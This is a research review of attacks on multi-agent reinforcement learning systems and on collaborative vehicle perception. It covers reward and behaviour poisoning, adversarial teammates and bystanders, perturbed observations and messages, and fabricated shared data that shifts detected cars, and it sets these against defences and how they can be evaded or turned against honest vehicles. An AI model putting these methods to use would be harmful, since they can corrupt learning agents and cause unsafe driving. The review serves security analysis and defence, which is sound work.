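The weight λ represents envy when agent j is ahead, and μ represents guilt when agent i is ahead. Agent i relies on accurate information about j's reward. Suppose μ is 0.5, agent i has earned 10 points, and agent j has earned 12 but reports 2. The guilt term then subtracts 4 points from agent i's reward, and i learns to leave more for j.

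*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) found that guilt works only if enough agents have it, whereas a few envious agents can sustain cooperation by punishing defectors. According to Chelărescu, agents without guilt can exploit those that have it, even if nobody lies. A false report that an innocent agent is far ahead could also lead envious agents to punish it.

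Agents that learn by watching experts depend on choosing the right expert. The prediction task that Ndousse and colleagues gave their novices minimises the average error over T steps:

J = (1/T) × Σ |s_(t+1) − ŝ_(t+1)|

Here s_(t+1) is what the novice sees next and ŝ_(t+1) is its prediction. The researchers also made expertise visible by changing each agent's colour from red to blue as it collected rewards and back to red after a penalty. Novices learned to wait while an expert found the correct order of tiles, then follow it.

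The simulator controlled the colours that signalled expertise, so no agent could fake them. On a real road, a similar signal would probably come from the vehicle itself, and an attacker could fake it. Novices also came to depend on experts. After about 500,000 episodes, one novice's performance fell when it had to act alone, but recovered when three-quarters of its later training was solo. An attacker could exploit this dependence by being a genuine expert until others relied on it. Ndousse and colleagues tested experts of different skill, but left experts with different goals to future work.

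### Poisoning through a peer's behaviour

An attacker can also corrupt what an agent learns without sending it rewards or posing as an expert. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who controls one agent while another is training. The victim learns the best response to the controlled agent's behaviour. If the attacker changes that behaviour in the right way, the best response becomes the policy the attacker wants. Attacks on a policy that has finished training work differently, because the victim can no longer adapt.

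A small example shows the limits of this method. The peer chooses action A or B. The victim earns 1 point for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch, and r points for doing nothing, where r is between 0 and 1. The attacker controls the peer and wants the victim to do nothing. If the peer chooses A with probability q, choosing A earns the victim q on average and choosing B earns 1 − q. One of these is always at least 0.5. The attacker's best plan is to have the peer choose A and B with equal probability, but even that works only if r is above 0.5, or at least 0.5 + ε if doing nothing must be better by a margin ε. An attacker who could alter the victim's rewards would just raise r above 1.

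A driver who behaves unpredictably around a learning car could teach it to hang back, but only if hanging back is already a fairly good option. The driver could not teach it a behavior that works badly no matter how other people drive.

Deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. This offers little protection, because Mohammadi and colleagues developed two search methods that both found effective attacks in their experiments. A search that finds no attack does not prove that the victim is safe.

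### When altered rewards are not enough

Reward poisoning means changing the rewards that agents receive or those in their training records. In these studies, the attacker usually sits between the agents and their environment or has access to the data. Authentication and access controls can help against such an attacker, but not against a peer that misuses its own legitimate account.

An attacker who can change rewards without limit can teach agents almost any behavior, but extreme values are easy to detect. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu and Lai (2023), examines what an attacker can do if the altered rewards must stay within the normal range of 0 to 1. The attacker also has to stop interfering once the agents follow the target policy, or the total interference will keep growing for as long as they run. Liu and Lai proved that under these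 conditions, in some games, an attacker who changes only rewards cannot teach certain target policies.

For example, suppose an attacker wants a car to stay on a slow road, where it earns 0.1 points a step. The car could instead turn onto a fast road, where it would earn 1 point a step, and many other trips start on that road. The attacker can cut the reward for the turn to 0 but no lower. Over two steps, the car would still earn 1 point by turning and only 0.2 by staying. To lower the rewards for driving on the fast road, the attacker would have to alter them on all those other trips too.

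Liu and Lai found a similar limit for attackers who can change agents' actions but not their rewards. An attacker who can change both is much stronger. Whenever an agent chooses an action other than the one the attacker wants, the attacker substitutes the desired action and sets the agent's reward to 0. In the example, the car never reaches the fast road and gets a reward of 0 for choosing it. The proof covers a broad class of learning methods. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the environment, but the desired actions must earn some reward.

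*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether a single learner is vulnerable to reward poisoning, provided that rewards and transitions between states are linear functions of a set of features. The test finds the largest margin, ε, by which altered rewards can make the attacker's target action better than every alternative without changing the target action's own reward. If ε is positive, the total tampering needed grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If ε is zero or negative, it grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes, even when the learner has no special defences.

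The researchers tried the test on three simulated control tasks, using approximations that fit the linear assumption. When the test labelled a task vulnerable, the attacker achieved its goal in 97% to 100% of cases. When it labelled a task robust, the attacker failed in 88% to 93% of cases, so the robust label was wrong about one time in ten. The label also applies to only one target policy, and an attacker who wants to cause any kind of disruption can choose another.

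### Why a team is not just several separate targets

The best action for one member of a team depends on what the others do, so an attacker who treats each learner separately may change more than necessary. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), shows this with two agents that learn from a shared set of past records. Each cell gives the first agent's reward, then the second's:

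| | Second agent takes action 1 | Second agent takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent takes action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| First agent takes action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the attacker wants both agents to take action 1. Action 1 already earns each agent 1 point more than action 2, whatever the other agent does, so agents that take account of each other's actions will choose it without any interference from the attacker.

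An attacker who analyses each agent alone sees only that action 1 has earned 3 or 1 and action 2 has earned 2 or 0. Suppose the agents took different actions in 90% of the records and the same action in the other 10%, with each group split equally between its two possible combinations. Action 1 then averages 1.2 points and action 2 averages 1.8. Action 2 looks better, so the attacker would alter rewards that needed no change.

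Wu and colleagues generalised this idea. Their attack makes each target action the best choice whatever the others do, so any rational agent will take it, even if it sees only its own rewards. For some games and records, this requires much smaller changes to the records than attacking the agents separately, and a standard optimisation method finds the smallest change required. But the records must include every combination of actions in every situation, because otherwise some learners could resist the attack. The researchers knew of no defence designed for teams that learn from shared records.

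A developer who checks each agent's data separately may therefore miss a small set of changes that matters only when the agents learn together.

### Protections and how attackers could get around them

Few studies appear to have tested protected incentive channels against an attacker, even in 2025 and 2026. Much of the recent work on gifts is about encouraging cooperation, and the 2026 test for reward poisoning covers only a single learner. Most of what follows is therefore inferred from how the mechanisms work.

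A cap on how many points one agent can give another would have blocked the 50-point gift. But a gift encourages cooperation only if it can exceed what the recipient loses by cooperating, which is why Yang and colleagues set the cap in Escape Room at 2. An attacker can use the same 2 points to reward an agent for staying put, and several attackers working together can each give the maximum.

Charging agents points for each gift discourages those that want to keep their points, but not saboteurs. The charge would have helped the PIMbot robot that tried to minimise its own reward. A high charge also discourages honest givers. Yang and colleagues found that if the charge is too high, gifts fall to zero before any agent has learned what they achieve. A budget limits the total an agent can give, but an attacker can save its gifts for when they will do the most damage.

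*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) mentions an earlier method that uses contracts so that only agents that behave in certain ways receive gifts. Somebody would still have to decide which behaviour deserves a reward.

Reputation systems are hard to design. Chelărescu lists rejecting rewards from agents with a bad reputation as a subject for future research, and warns that an attacker could cooperate to gain trust before a more damaging betrayal. Another proposal is to probe agents repeatedly and classify them by their responses, but this assumes that an agent that cheats once will always be a cheat. An attacker could also escape a bad reputation by rejoining under a new identity, unless the operator controls who gets an identity.

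Letting agents refuse rewards would help a victim that recognises a harmful one, but it would also help selfish agents. The PIMbot robot that ignored incoming rewards earned more than its partners because they could not use rewards to make it pull the lever, a job that reduces the earnings of whoever does it. If every agent refused rewards, none would pull the lever, as was the case before agents could reward each other.

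Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest that agents should keep exploring independently of the rewards they exchange, or that a central unit should manage the exchange. Independent exploration gives an agent a chance to discover that a rewarded action is bad, but on a road such experiments are risky. A central unit could cap rewards and spot unusual ones, but researchers developed incentive channels partly for agents with different owners, who may not accept a common authority.

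An owner could also record environment rewards separately and raise an alarm if they fall while the agent's total reward rises. This would catch the exploited agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose environment reward fell from −2 to −3. It would also flag the honest lever-puller in Escape Room, which gives up 1 point so that its partner can earn 10. The group's total environment reward does not distinguish the two cases either, because it rises in both, from −4 to −3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 0 to 9 in Escape Room. To tell them apart, the owners would have to agree on what counts as a fair division.

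## How much access an attacker needs

Once a team of agents has finished training, an attacker can't change what the agents have learned but may still be able to cause them to make bad decisions. Sceptics doubt that this threatens real systems, because many published attacks require the attacker to read the victims' neural networks and alter their sensor readings. The 2020 StarCraft attack required both. Later attacks require less, though each still needs something that would be hard to obtain.

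Access includes both what an attacker knows and what they can change. Researchers usually call an attack "black-box" because the attacker knows little about the system, even if they can change a great deal.

| Level of access | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Full model access | The agents' networks and what they observe | Some observations or messages |
| One team member | The whole simulated scene during practice, then only that member's view | That member's actions |
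| An outsider | The outsider's own view and how each practice game ended | The outsider's actions |
| Sight of observations and actions | What the agents observe and do | One agent's observations at a time |
| Sight of observations alone | What the agents observe | Their observations |
| No sight of the agents' data | How many agents there are, and the size and range of their observations | Their observations |

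The attacker in the last row of the table knows almost nothing about the system but can still write false values into the agents' sensors. An outsider, such as the driver of a nearby car, normally cannot do this and needs the least control over the system.

### Full access to the networks

An attacker with full access can make a team less safe with little effect on its task reward. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams trained to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. Their attacker slightly alters the observations of a few randomly chosen agents to raise the safety cost while leaving the reward almost unchanged, so an operator who monitors only the reward would see nothing wrong.

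The healthy agents may compensate. If one robot swerves, for example, its neighbours can move aside. The attack allows for this by choosing the compromised agents' actions, a, to solve

max over a of [min over v of Q_c(s, a, b + v)]

Here Q_c is the predicted safety cost in situation s, b is what the healthy agents would normally do, and v is a limited correction to their actions. The attacker picks the actions that do the most harm even after the best correction, then looks for small changes to the observations that will lead to those actions. In several simulated tasks, this attack raised the safety cost more than earlier observation attacks did.

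Zhu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the added safety cost. The limit grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, but only linearly with the size of the changes to their observations. Going from one compromised agent to two can therefore quadruple the limit, while doubling the size of the changes only doubles it. The actual harm may be well below the limit, but the result suggests that operators should worry most about how many agents an intruder can reach.

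Attackers can also target the messages between agents. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) gave an attacker full knowledge of the networks and let it alter some of the messages reaching one agent at a time. Their method chooses the victim, the messages and the moment using gradients, which measure how strongly each input affects a network's output. In the largest of five games, up to 20 cars crossed four junctions, and each car could only stop or go. When the cars shared their raw observations, attacks on roughly a quarter of the steps raised collisions from 0.14 to about 12 per game. The most damaging attack caused 22 but interfered about three times as often.

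Timing mattered a great deal. One older rule for choosing when to attack changed the victim's action every time, yet collisions stayed below 0.2 per game, presumably because it picked moments when stopping and going were both safe. According to the study's published summary, Standen and colleagues' method had the largest effect in half of their 30 scenarios, and in those it did 42% better on average than earlier methods.

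The same attacks did little to cars that had learned their own signalling code. Collisions in the large traffic game never averaged more than 0.67. The limit on the attacker may explain this as much as the code does. Each signal was a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1, so neighbouring signals were a distance of 2 apart. The attacker could move a message by at most 1, which is no more than halfway to another signal. An attacker able to replace whole messages might do much more damage.

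In a navigation game, several light attacks helped the team, raising its reward from 1.56 to about 2. The attack method assumes well-trained victims, but Standen and colleagues concluded that these agents had not learned to make the best choices.

### Control of one team member

The best-known attack from inside a team is Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI). *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo et al., 2023) assumes that the attacker controls one agent and has no access to the internal workings of the others. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng et al., 2025) agrees that one weak or dishonest agent is an easier target than many, but its attack corrupts the rewards of agents that are still learning.

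An attacker could simply train its agent to make the team fail, as Gleave did with opponents in two-player games. AMI adds a bonus for steering the other agents. A common measure of influence is mutual information:

I = H(victim's next action, given the situation) − H(victim's next action, given the situation and the attacker's action)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a victim is equally likely to go or wait, so the first term is 1 bit. If the attacker's action fully determines the victim's choice, the second term is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit.

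This measure does not separate the attacker's influence on the victims from the victims' influence on the attacker. Because the victims' policies are fixed while the attacker is still learning, the attacker may find it easier to adapt to the victims than to change their actions. It can reduce the second term by choosing actions that fit what the victims were about to do. Li and colleagues therefore drop that term.

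The first term alone would reward the attacker for making victims behave randomly, which may not be the worst thing they could do. AMI instead gives each victim a target action. A separate network learns to predict the victims' behaviour, and the attacker's bonus depends on the predicted probability p of the target action, averaged over the actions the attacker might take. When victims choose from a fixed list of actions, the bonus for each victim works out as

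−2 × (1 − p)

If p rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the bonus rises from −1.4 to −0.8. The attacker's total reward is the damage to the team plus a chosen weight times this bonus. The bonus is also high when a victim would have chosen the target action anyway, so it does not purely measure influence.

A second learning agent observes the whole simulated scene and picks a target action for every victim at each step. It learns by trial and error which targets lead to the most damage over the whole game. Because it trains alongside the attacker, it also learns which victims the attacker can influence. After training, the attacker acts on its own observations and no longer needs the second agent.

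Li and colleagues tested AMI on six StarCraft tasks and six tasks in which several agents control the joints of one simulated robot. It did more damage than four other attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks. In one battle of ten Marines against eleven, the attacker's movements split its teammates into two groups that reached the enemy at different times. The teammates also scattered their fire instead of concentrating it on one enemy. When the researchers restored the dropped term, the attack became weaker, and in one simulated-robot task it did worse than an attacker with no influence bonus.

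The researchers also tested AMI on ten small robots that had learned to gather in an indoor arena. They trained the attacker in a simulator, then tested each attack method ten times on the real robots. AMI left the robots significantly farther apart than any other attack did. In the example the paper shows, one of the nine victims joined the attacker instead of the main group under AMI, while all nine gathered as usual under the other attacks.

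### Control of an outsider

An attacker may be unable to control any agent on the team. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses bystanders, such as other cars on the road. The attacker does not know the victims' rewards, so it counts damage to the victims and delays to their task as success. During training, it receives the result only when a game ends. A network given the bystanders' observations estimates how much each step contributed, and is trained to make these estimates add up to the final result.

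| Task | Wins without attack | Wins under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft: one Marine on each side | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft: one Colossus against 30 Zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft: eight Marines on each side | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft: ten mixed units on each side | 96% | 0% |
| Simulated highway: three cars | 100% | 12% |
| Simulated intersection: one car | 72% | 28% |

Both driving tests used three attacking cars. Three cars working together could probably block or hit a fourth even if a careful human were driving it, so the results, though they look alarming, don't show how much the learned policy contributed.

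Comparison with less skilful attackers partly shows how much of the damage comes from the mere presence of extra cars or soldiers. On the highway, bystanders that Peng and colleagues trained with a conventional reward cut wins by about 25%, against 90% for those trained with the new method. In a StarCraft battle with eight Marines on each side, the figures were 20% and 80%. Presence alone therefore explains little of the damage in those two tasks. It could explain more at the intersection, where the figures were 30% and 45%. In a harder StarCraft battle, both methods cut wins by about 90%.

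### Altering observations without seeing the networks

An attacker who can record what agents observe and do can train copies of them, then use the copies to find false observations that will cause a harmful action. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with a learned policy that picks one victim and one harmful action at each step, and tests the combination in eight environments: four StarCraft battles, two football games and two navigation tasks.

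With eight Marines on each side, the new attack cut the team's wins from 100% to zero, compared with 25% under AMI and 32% under the 2020 attack. But random noise on every agent's observations cut wins to 6%, and it was more effective than the new attack in the two largest battles. The noise's biggest change to any one number was 0.33, compared with 0.12 for the new attack. The noise was also easier to detect. A detector scored 0.86 against it and 0.59 against the new attack, on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms.

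Chen and colleagues call control of a team member's actions a strong assumption that rarely holds in practice, but their own attacker has this control while it is training and gives it up only for the final attack.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to see actions. Teammates' observations usually overlap or are related, so a network can learn to predict one agent's observation from the others'. Their Misalign attack then looks for small changes that make these predictions as bad as possible:

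maximise (1/n) × Σ ‖f(o′₋ᵢ) − o′ᵢ‖²

Here n is the number of agents, o′ᵢ is the altered observation of agent i, o′₋ᵢ is the altered observations of all the other agents, and f is the prediction network. The attacker can change each number in an observation by at most a fixed amount, ε. The aim is to give agents conflicting observations, because two robots that see the same target in different places, for example, will struggle to catch it together.

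The second attack, Hadamard, works without reading any observations. It shifts the agents' observations in perpendicular directions, using rows of 1s and −1s multiplied by ε. With four numbers per observation, one agent's shift might be (+ε, +ε, +ε, +ε) and another's (+ε, −ε, +ε, −ε). These shifts are perpendicular because multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero.

The researchers tried both attacks in 22 environments: ten food-gathering tasks, six warehouse tasks and six StarCraft battles. In six of the food-gathering tasks, at least one attack matched or beat an attack that trained copies of the victims. In two StarCraft battles, Misalign did almost as well as an attack with full model access. As few as 1,000 steps of recorded observations could be enough to prepare Misalign. At the largest values of ε, it made one food-gathering task take 286% longer, but at small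 values it sometimes made tasks slightly quicker.

Misalign still worked well when it altered the observations of only half the agents, but that is a lot of access for an attacker with so little knowledge. Andam and colleagues compare Misalign to intercepting data on its way to the agents, and Hadamard to feeding false signals to GPS or lidar, but they don't explain how an attacker would do either.

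### Is it the attack or the loss of a teammate?

A team may fail because an attacker has misled its members, or just because one of them has stopped doing its job. Peng and colleagues raise this objection to AMI. They found that making one team member act at random can also greatly increase failures, though they don't say by how much. The fair test is how many more games a team loses to a skilled attacker than to a useless teammate:

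added harm = wins with a random teammate − wins under attack

In Lin and colleagues' 2020 experiment, the attack lowered the team's win rate by only 3.4 percentage points more than a randomly acting teammate did, because the team already lost nearly every game with the random teammate. Random behaviour accounted for 84% of the drop in reward.

Other kinds of attack need different comparisons.

| Attack | Fair comparison | Who reports one |
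|---|---|---|
| Misleads or controls a team member | A teammate that acts at random or is missing | Lin and colleagues, for random actions |
| Controls outsiders | The same number of harmless outsiders | Peng and colleagues report only less skilful attackers |
| Alters observations | Random noise of the same size | Andam and colleagues; Chen and colleagues use larger noise |
| Alters messages | No messages at all | Sun and colleagues |

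Andam and colleagues made the strictest comparison with random noise. They tried several kinds and compared their attacks with whichever did the most damage at each size. Their Hadamard attack consistently did more damage than that noise in the food-gathering and warehouse tasks, but hardly more in three of the six StarCraft battles.

Li and colleagues compared AMI only with other attacks, so their StarCraft results don't show how much of the harm came from losing a fighter. The robot experiment is better evidence that AMI does more than remove a teammate, because a missing robot could not have led another one away from the group. None of the other attacks did this either.

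Added harm from an attacker would be easier to detect in teams with strength to spare than in evenly matched battles like that one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, such teams still won an estimated half of their games with an agent acting at random. If an attacker reduced their wins to zero, plain failure could not explain the difference. None of these studies reports such a test.

### What sceptics can still say

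Most tests of attacks on trained teams use games and simulators. Work on shared vehicle perception and trading agents comes closer to practical use, but among the attacks described here, only AMI has been tried on physical machines, which were small robots in an indoor arena. The driving simulator Peng and colleagues used deliberately leaves out perception, so its cars never interpret camera images. An attack on real cars or road signs might also have to get past an override.

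The amount of practice needed may be the greatest obstacle for an outsider. With two attacking bystanders and eight Marines on each side, Peng and colleagues needed about 2 million practice games. At one minute per attempt, that many attempts on a real road would take almost four years of continuous driving, and the operator would probably update its software many times in that period. An outsider therefore needs a good simulator and a copy of the victims to run in it, even if the outsider never inspects their networks. AMI attackers also train in a simulator. Misalign needs far less preparation, but its attacker must be able to alter the agents' observations.

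Every attack described here requires a lot of at least one of three things: knowledge, control or practice. A real attacker might not need any of them, since someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi can step in front of it.

Researchers reply that a security test doesn't have to imitate a typical attacker. Zhu and colleagues defend full access as a way to audit a system and find weaknesses that milder tests miss. Gross and colleagues note that developers have this access to their own systems. On this view, developers can learn what could go wrong from a successful full-access attack, but they need separate evidence about attackers to judge how likely it is.

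This is a good reason for developers to run such tests, but it does not mean that the published success rates predict how often real attacks would succeed. An attacker's access also depends on how long the model stays secret. If all the cars in a fleet run the same policy, an attacker who extracts the software from one car can practise on a copy of the network they all use.

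## Whether false data shared between vehicles leads to unsafe driving

An attacker normally has to interfere with a car's sensors to change what it observes. Collaborative perception gives the attacker another way, because the car also accepts observations from other vehicles and from roadside units, which are fixed sensors with a radio link. These observations matter most in areas the car's own sensors can't cover, where the car has no way to check them.

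### What vehicles share

Vehicles can share observations at three stages of processing. In early fusion, they send raw data such as lidar point clouds, which keeps the most detail but uses a lot of bandwidth. In late fusion, they send lists of detected objects, each with a box marking its position and size. In intermediate fusion, each vehicle runs its sensor data through the first part of a neural network and sends the result, called a feature map. The map is a grid of the scene from above, and each cell contains numbers that describe what seems to be there.

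The receiver shifts and rotates each incoming map to match its own position, then combines the maps cell by cell, often giving some senders more weight than others. The rest of the network uses the combined map to predict boxes around objects. In late fusion, the receiver merges the vehicles' lists of boxes and, where several overlap, keeps the one with the highest confidence score.

Most research uses intermediate fusion, which is the hardest to attack because false features have to outweigh genuine ones. The industry standards for sharing detected objects, SAE's J3224 and ETSI's Collective Perception Message, correspond to late fusion. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, call attacks on late fusion trivial because an attacker can send a shifted bounding box that overrides the correct one. A car that relies on the standard messages may therefore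 be easier to deceive than the cars in most experiments.

Someone who controls a car's software can add a nonexistent object to a message before the car signs it, so a valid digital signature does not guarantee that the report is true. Secure hardware could confirm that the car ran approved software, but Zhang and colleagues consider the added delay too long for real-time sharing.

### From wrong detections to wrong driving

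Early research tested whether false messages could disrupt object detection. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested networks that shared camera features, as a fleet of drones might, and networks that shared lidar features between self-driving cars. Changes too small to notice in one agent's features made the receivers miss real objects and detect imaginary ones. The attack weakened as more honest agents joined and strengthened when several attackers coordinated their messages. An attacker without a copy of the victim's network had little success unless it could record the victim's messages and train an imitation that produced similar features. Developers who knew what kind of attack to expect could train the network to resist it almost perfectly.

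By 2024, researchers could use false shared data to add or remove a chosen object in what another vehicle detects. A false object affects driving most when it is close to the victim vehicle, but there the victim's own sensors can contradict it. Attackers can avoid the contradiction by targeting the victim's blind spots, but these tend to be farther away. In one blind-spot attack that Zhang and colleagues examined, the nearest error was more than 20 metres from the victim.

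Their own attack, published in May 2026, avoids this trade-off by slightly shifting the apparent position of a real car that the victim can see. The attacker chooses a car near the victim, calculates the lidar returns it would produce in a false position, and converts these into features using its own copy of the perception network. Honest vehicles still report the true position, so the attacker multiplies its false features by between 1.2 and 3 to outweigh theirs, and a small neural network adjusts the result to suit the scene. The process takes 36 milliseconds, fast enough to repeat for every frame of sensor data. In tests with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, the attack moved the detected box close to its intended position in 75% to 94% of simulated cases and 76% of cases from real recordings.

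### How half a metre becomes a lane change

Cars usually base driving decisions on more than one frame. A tracker links detections over time and estimates how fast each object is moving. A predictor extends the object's path a few seconds ahead, and a planner brakes if that path comes too close to the car. A small error in position can grow through these steps because the tracker estimates movement from changes in position.

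Suppose a car is driving straight ahead in the lane next to the victim's. Over three frames, a tenth of a second apart, the attacker moves its apparent position sideways by 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5 metres. The car now seems to be drifting towards the victim's lane at about 1.7 metres per second. If the predictor assumes that this will continue for two seconds, the final error is

0.5 + (0.5 / 0.3) × 2 = 3.8 metres

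This is about the width of a traffic lane, although the car's apparent position was never more than half a metre wrong.

Real trackers smooth out sudden changes, which removes part of the shift. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, shifts of up to 0.5 metres per frame typically produced about 1.4 metres of cumulative tracking error, and this led to an average error of 3 to 5 metres along the predicted path. The attacker observed the traffic and revised its plan at every frame.

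The researchers first tried this on recorded traffic, where the victim cannot react. They counted a case as dangerous if the predicted distance between the two cars fell below 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking in common driving software. They also tested their own defence, PoseGuard, and set every defence to raise a false alarm in 5% of cases without an attack.

| | Simulated recordings | Real recordings |
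|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 102 | 45 |
| Dangerous cases | 19–50% | 7–11% |
| Attacks caught by earlier defences | 5–13% | 4–7% |
| Attacks caught by PoseGuard | 58–84% | 49–53% |

Random guessing would also catch 5% of attacks at this setting, so some of the earlier defences were almost useless here. The attack was much less dangerous in the real recordings, but PoseGuard also caught only about half the attempts. Part of the difference in danger probably comes from spacing, since the predicted closest distance without an attack averaged about 7.1 metres in the real recordings and 4.6 metres in the simulated ones.

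### What happened when the victim could react

Zhang and colleagues then used the driving simulator CARLA, where the victim's driving affects what happens next. One version of the attack made a car in the next lane appear to move into the victim's lane. The victim braked needlessly in 9 of 12 runs and lost about half its speed within a second on average. The other version made a stopped car that partly blocked the lane appear to be out of the way. Collision risk rose in 4 of 10 runs, in which the victim braked late and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. The paper also shows two crashes, at 12 and 14 kilometres per hour.

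These percentages come from only 22 runs. If the runs were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be 43% to 95% for needless braking and 12% to 74% for higher collision risk. On some roads, the victim braked in one run but not when the researchers repeated it. The victim was also travelling at only about 22 kilometres per hour, so the results don't show what would happen on a motorway, where sudden braking is more dangerous.

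In the simulator, only the victim and the attacker shared data, so the victim had no accurate data from a third car to check the false position against. This made the attack easier, although it may be realistic while few vehicles share data.

Some attacks failed after the false data reached the victim. The tracker sometimes smoothed out the shift, and the planner did not react to a false lane change that was far enough ahead. The attack also worked poorly on cars crossing at right angles, because the predictor predicted that they would keep moving across the road.

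### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs a vehicle in the sharing network, a suitable car near the victim, and a copy of the perception model, possibly from its own vehicle. Using different models in different vehicles offers limited protection. When Zhang and colleagues prepared the attack on one model and used it against another, it still shifted the box in 87.5% of cases.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, reduced the need for access further by training an attack in advance on a stand-in for the victim's system. Once trained, the attack needed only the features that vehicles were broadcasting and took about 2 milliseconds per frame. They measured the damage in average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The attack cut the score from 89.9 to 6.3 against one method of sharing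 between different types of vehicle. Against another method, which compresses features into a limited set of codes, the score was still 70.9. In these tests, the stand-in belonged to the same family of systems as the victim, though the researchers report that the attack also worked across families. They did not measure how the loss of detection affected driving.

The May 2026 attack does not require the victim's tracker, predictor or planner, but it assumes that these are separate modules. The researchers did not test driving systems that use one network for everything from sensing to steering. They also used open-source research software, and commercial systems may have undisclosed defences.

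### How vehicles check one another

Most defences check for disagreement between vehicles. With one of them, CAD, each vehicle shares a map of occupied and free space, and the system raises an alarm if a detected object covers space marked free on another vehicle's map. This can expose an invented car on an empty road. But if an attacker shifts a real car's reported position by less than half a metre, it still mostly overlaps the true position, and CAD caught only 4.6% of such shifts in tests by Zhang and colleagues. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) points out that CAD also fails in places no honest vehicle can see, and that the shared maps help an attacker find them.

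ROBOSAC uses consensus sampling, which combines data from random groups of partners until a group's results roughly match what the receiving car detects alone. To measure the match, it compares the two lists of detected objects and divides the number of objects on both lists by the number on at least one. If one list has 20 objects and the other is missing one of them, the score is 19/20, or 95%. ROBOSAC can therefore detect a partner that corrupts the whole scene, but may accept one that hides a single approaching car.

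Trust scores add up evidence over time. A simple version is

trust = (1 + correct reports) / (2 + all reports)

Suppose a vehicle reports on 20 objects in every frame and always gives false data about the same one. After ten frames, it has made 190 correct reports and 10 false ones, so its trust score is 191/202, or 95%. More frames do not lower the score, because correct reports keep accumulating along with the false ones.

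*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SABER, which keeps a separate score for each suspicious pair of vehicle and object. The lowest of these scores limits the vehicle's overall trust. In the example, the score for the false object would be 1/12, or about 8%. SABER looks for persistent lies because a brief error often has no effect on driving. One tracker cited in the paper forgets an object only after 60 consecutive missed detections, or two seconds. In a simulated left turn, continuously hiding one oncoming car from the victim caused a collision. SABER does not cover a vehicle that withholds information by falsely claiming that an object is out of its view.

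Comparing whole feature maps also makes small manipulations harder to detect. The half-metre shift changes only about 50 of 140,000 cells, and it lowered the attacker's average trust score in one such defence, LUCIA, only from 0.509 to 0.494. PoseGuard avoids this by checking only objects that could affect the car's planned path. If the shared detection of such an object differs from what the car's own sensors show, PoseGuard compares the vehicles' features in that small area.

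PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification that lets false features outweigh honest ones, so an attacker could respond by not amplifying them. In the tests with larger shifts, unamplified attacks still succeeded in 42% to 68% of simulated cases, and PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of them. The attacker gives up only part of its success and becomes much harder to catch, though Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for the attacker.

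Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be too high when attacks are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 objects that reach the final check is false, and the check catches 80% of these false objects. A thousand checks would produce about 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 correct ones. Fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real, so a car that excluded a partner after every alarm would mostly exclude partners that had sent accurate data.

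### Making an honest vehicle look dishonest

An attacker can exploit this practice of dropping partners without hacking a car or sending a message. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the SABER team, presents physical objects that look different to lidar from different directions. One is a hollow frame with two parallel side panels. A car directly behind it scans through the gap and reports an empty road, while cars to the side report a vehicle. Every car accurately reports what its lidar detects, but the defence treats the one that disagrees with the rest as untrustworthy.

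A car with a reshaped rear was the most effective shape against MATE, a system that assigns trust scores to vehicles. In simulated traffic, MATE distrusted the targeted honest vehicle in up to 88% of scenarios, compared with 13% when the object was an ordinary car. In real recordings, the figures were 55% and 28%. The results with ordinary cars are also a problem, because MATE often distrusted an honest vehicle when nobody was attacking.

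Excluding the honest vehicle from every frame lowered the group's average precision by 5 to 11 points. The researchers did not test how this would affect driving. They built full-size versions of two of the objects and scanned them with a real lidar on a closed road. The detection network missed both objects from behind and recognised them from the side, as intended, but all the vehicles were stationary.

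ROBOSAC mostly resisted this attack because it is not sensitive enough to detect false data about one object, which is also why it overlooks a single hidden car. The researchers found that the more sensitive defences they studied, which could detect such data, were generally easier to turn against an honest vehicle. Trimmed averages can similarly discard the only true report of an icy road.

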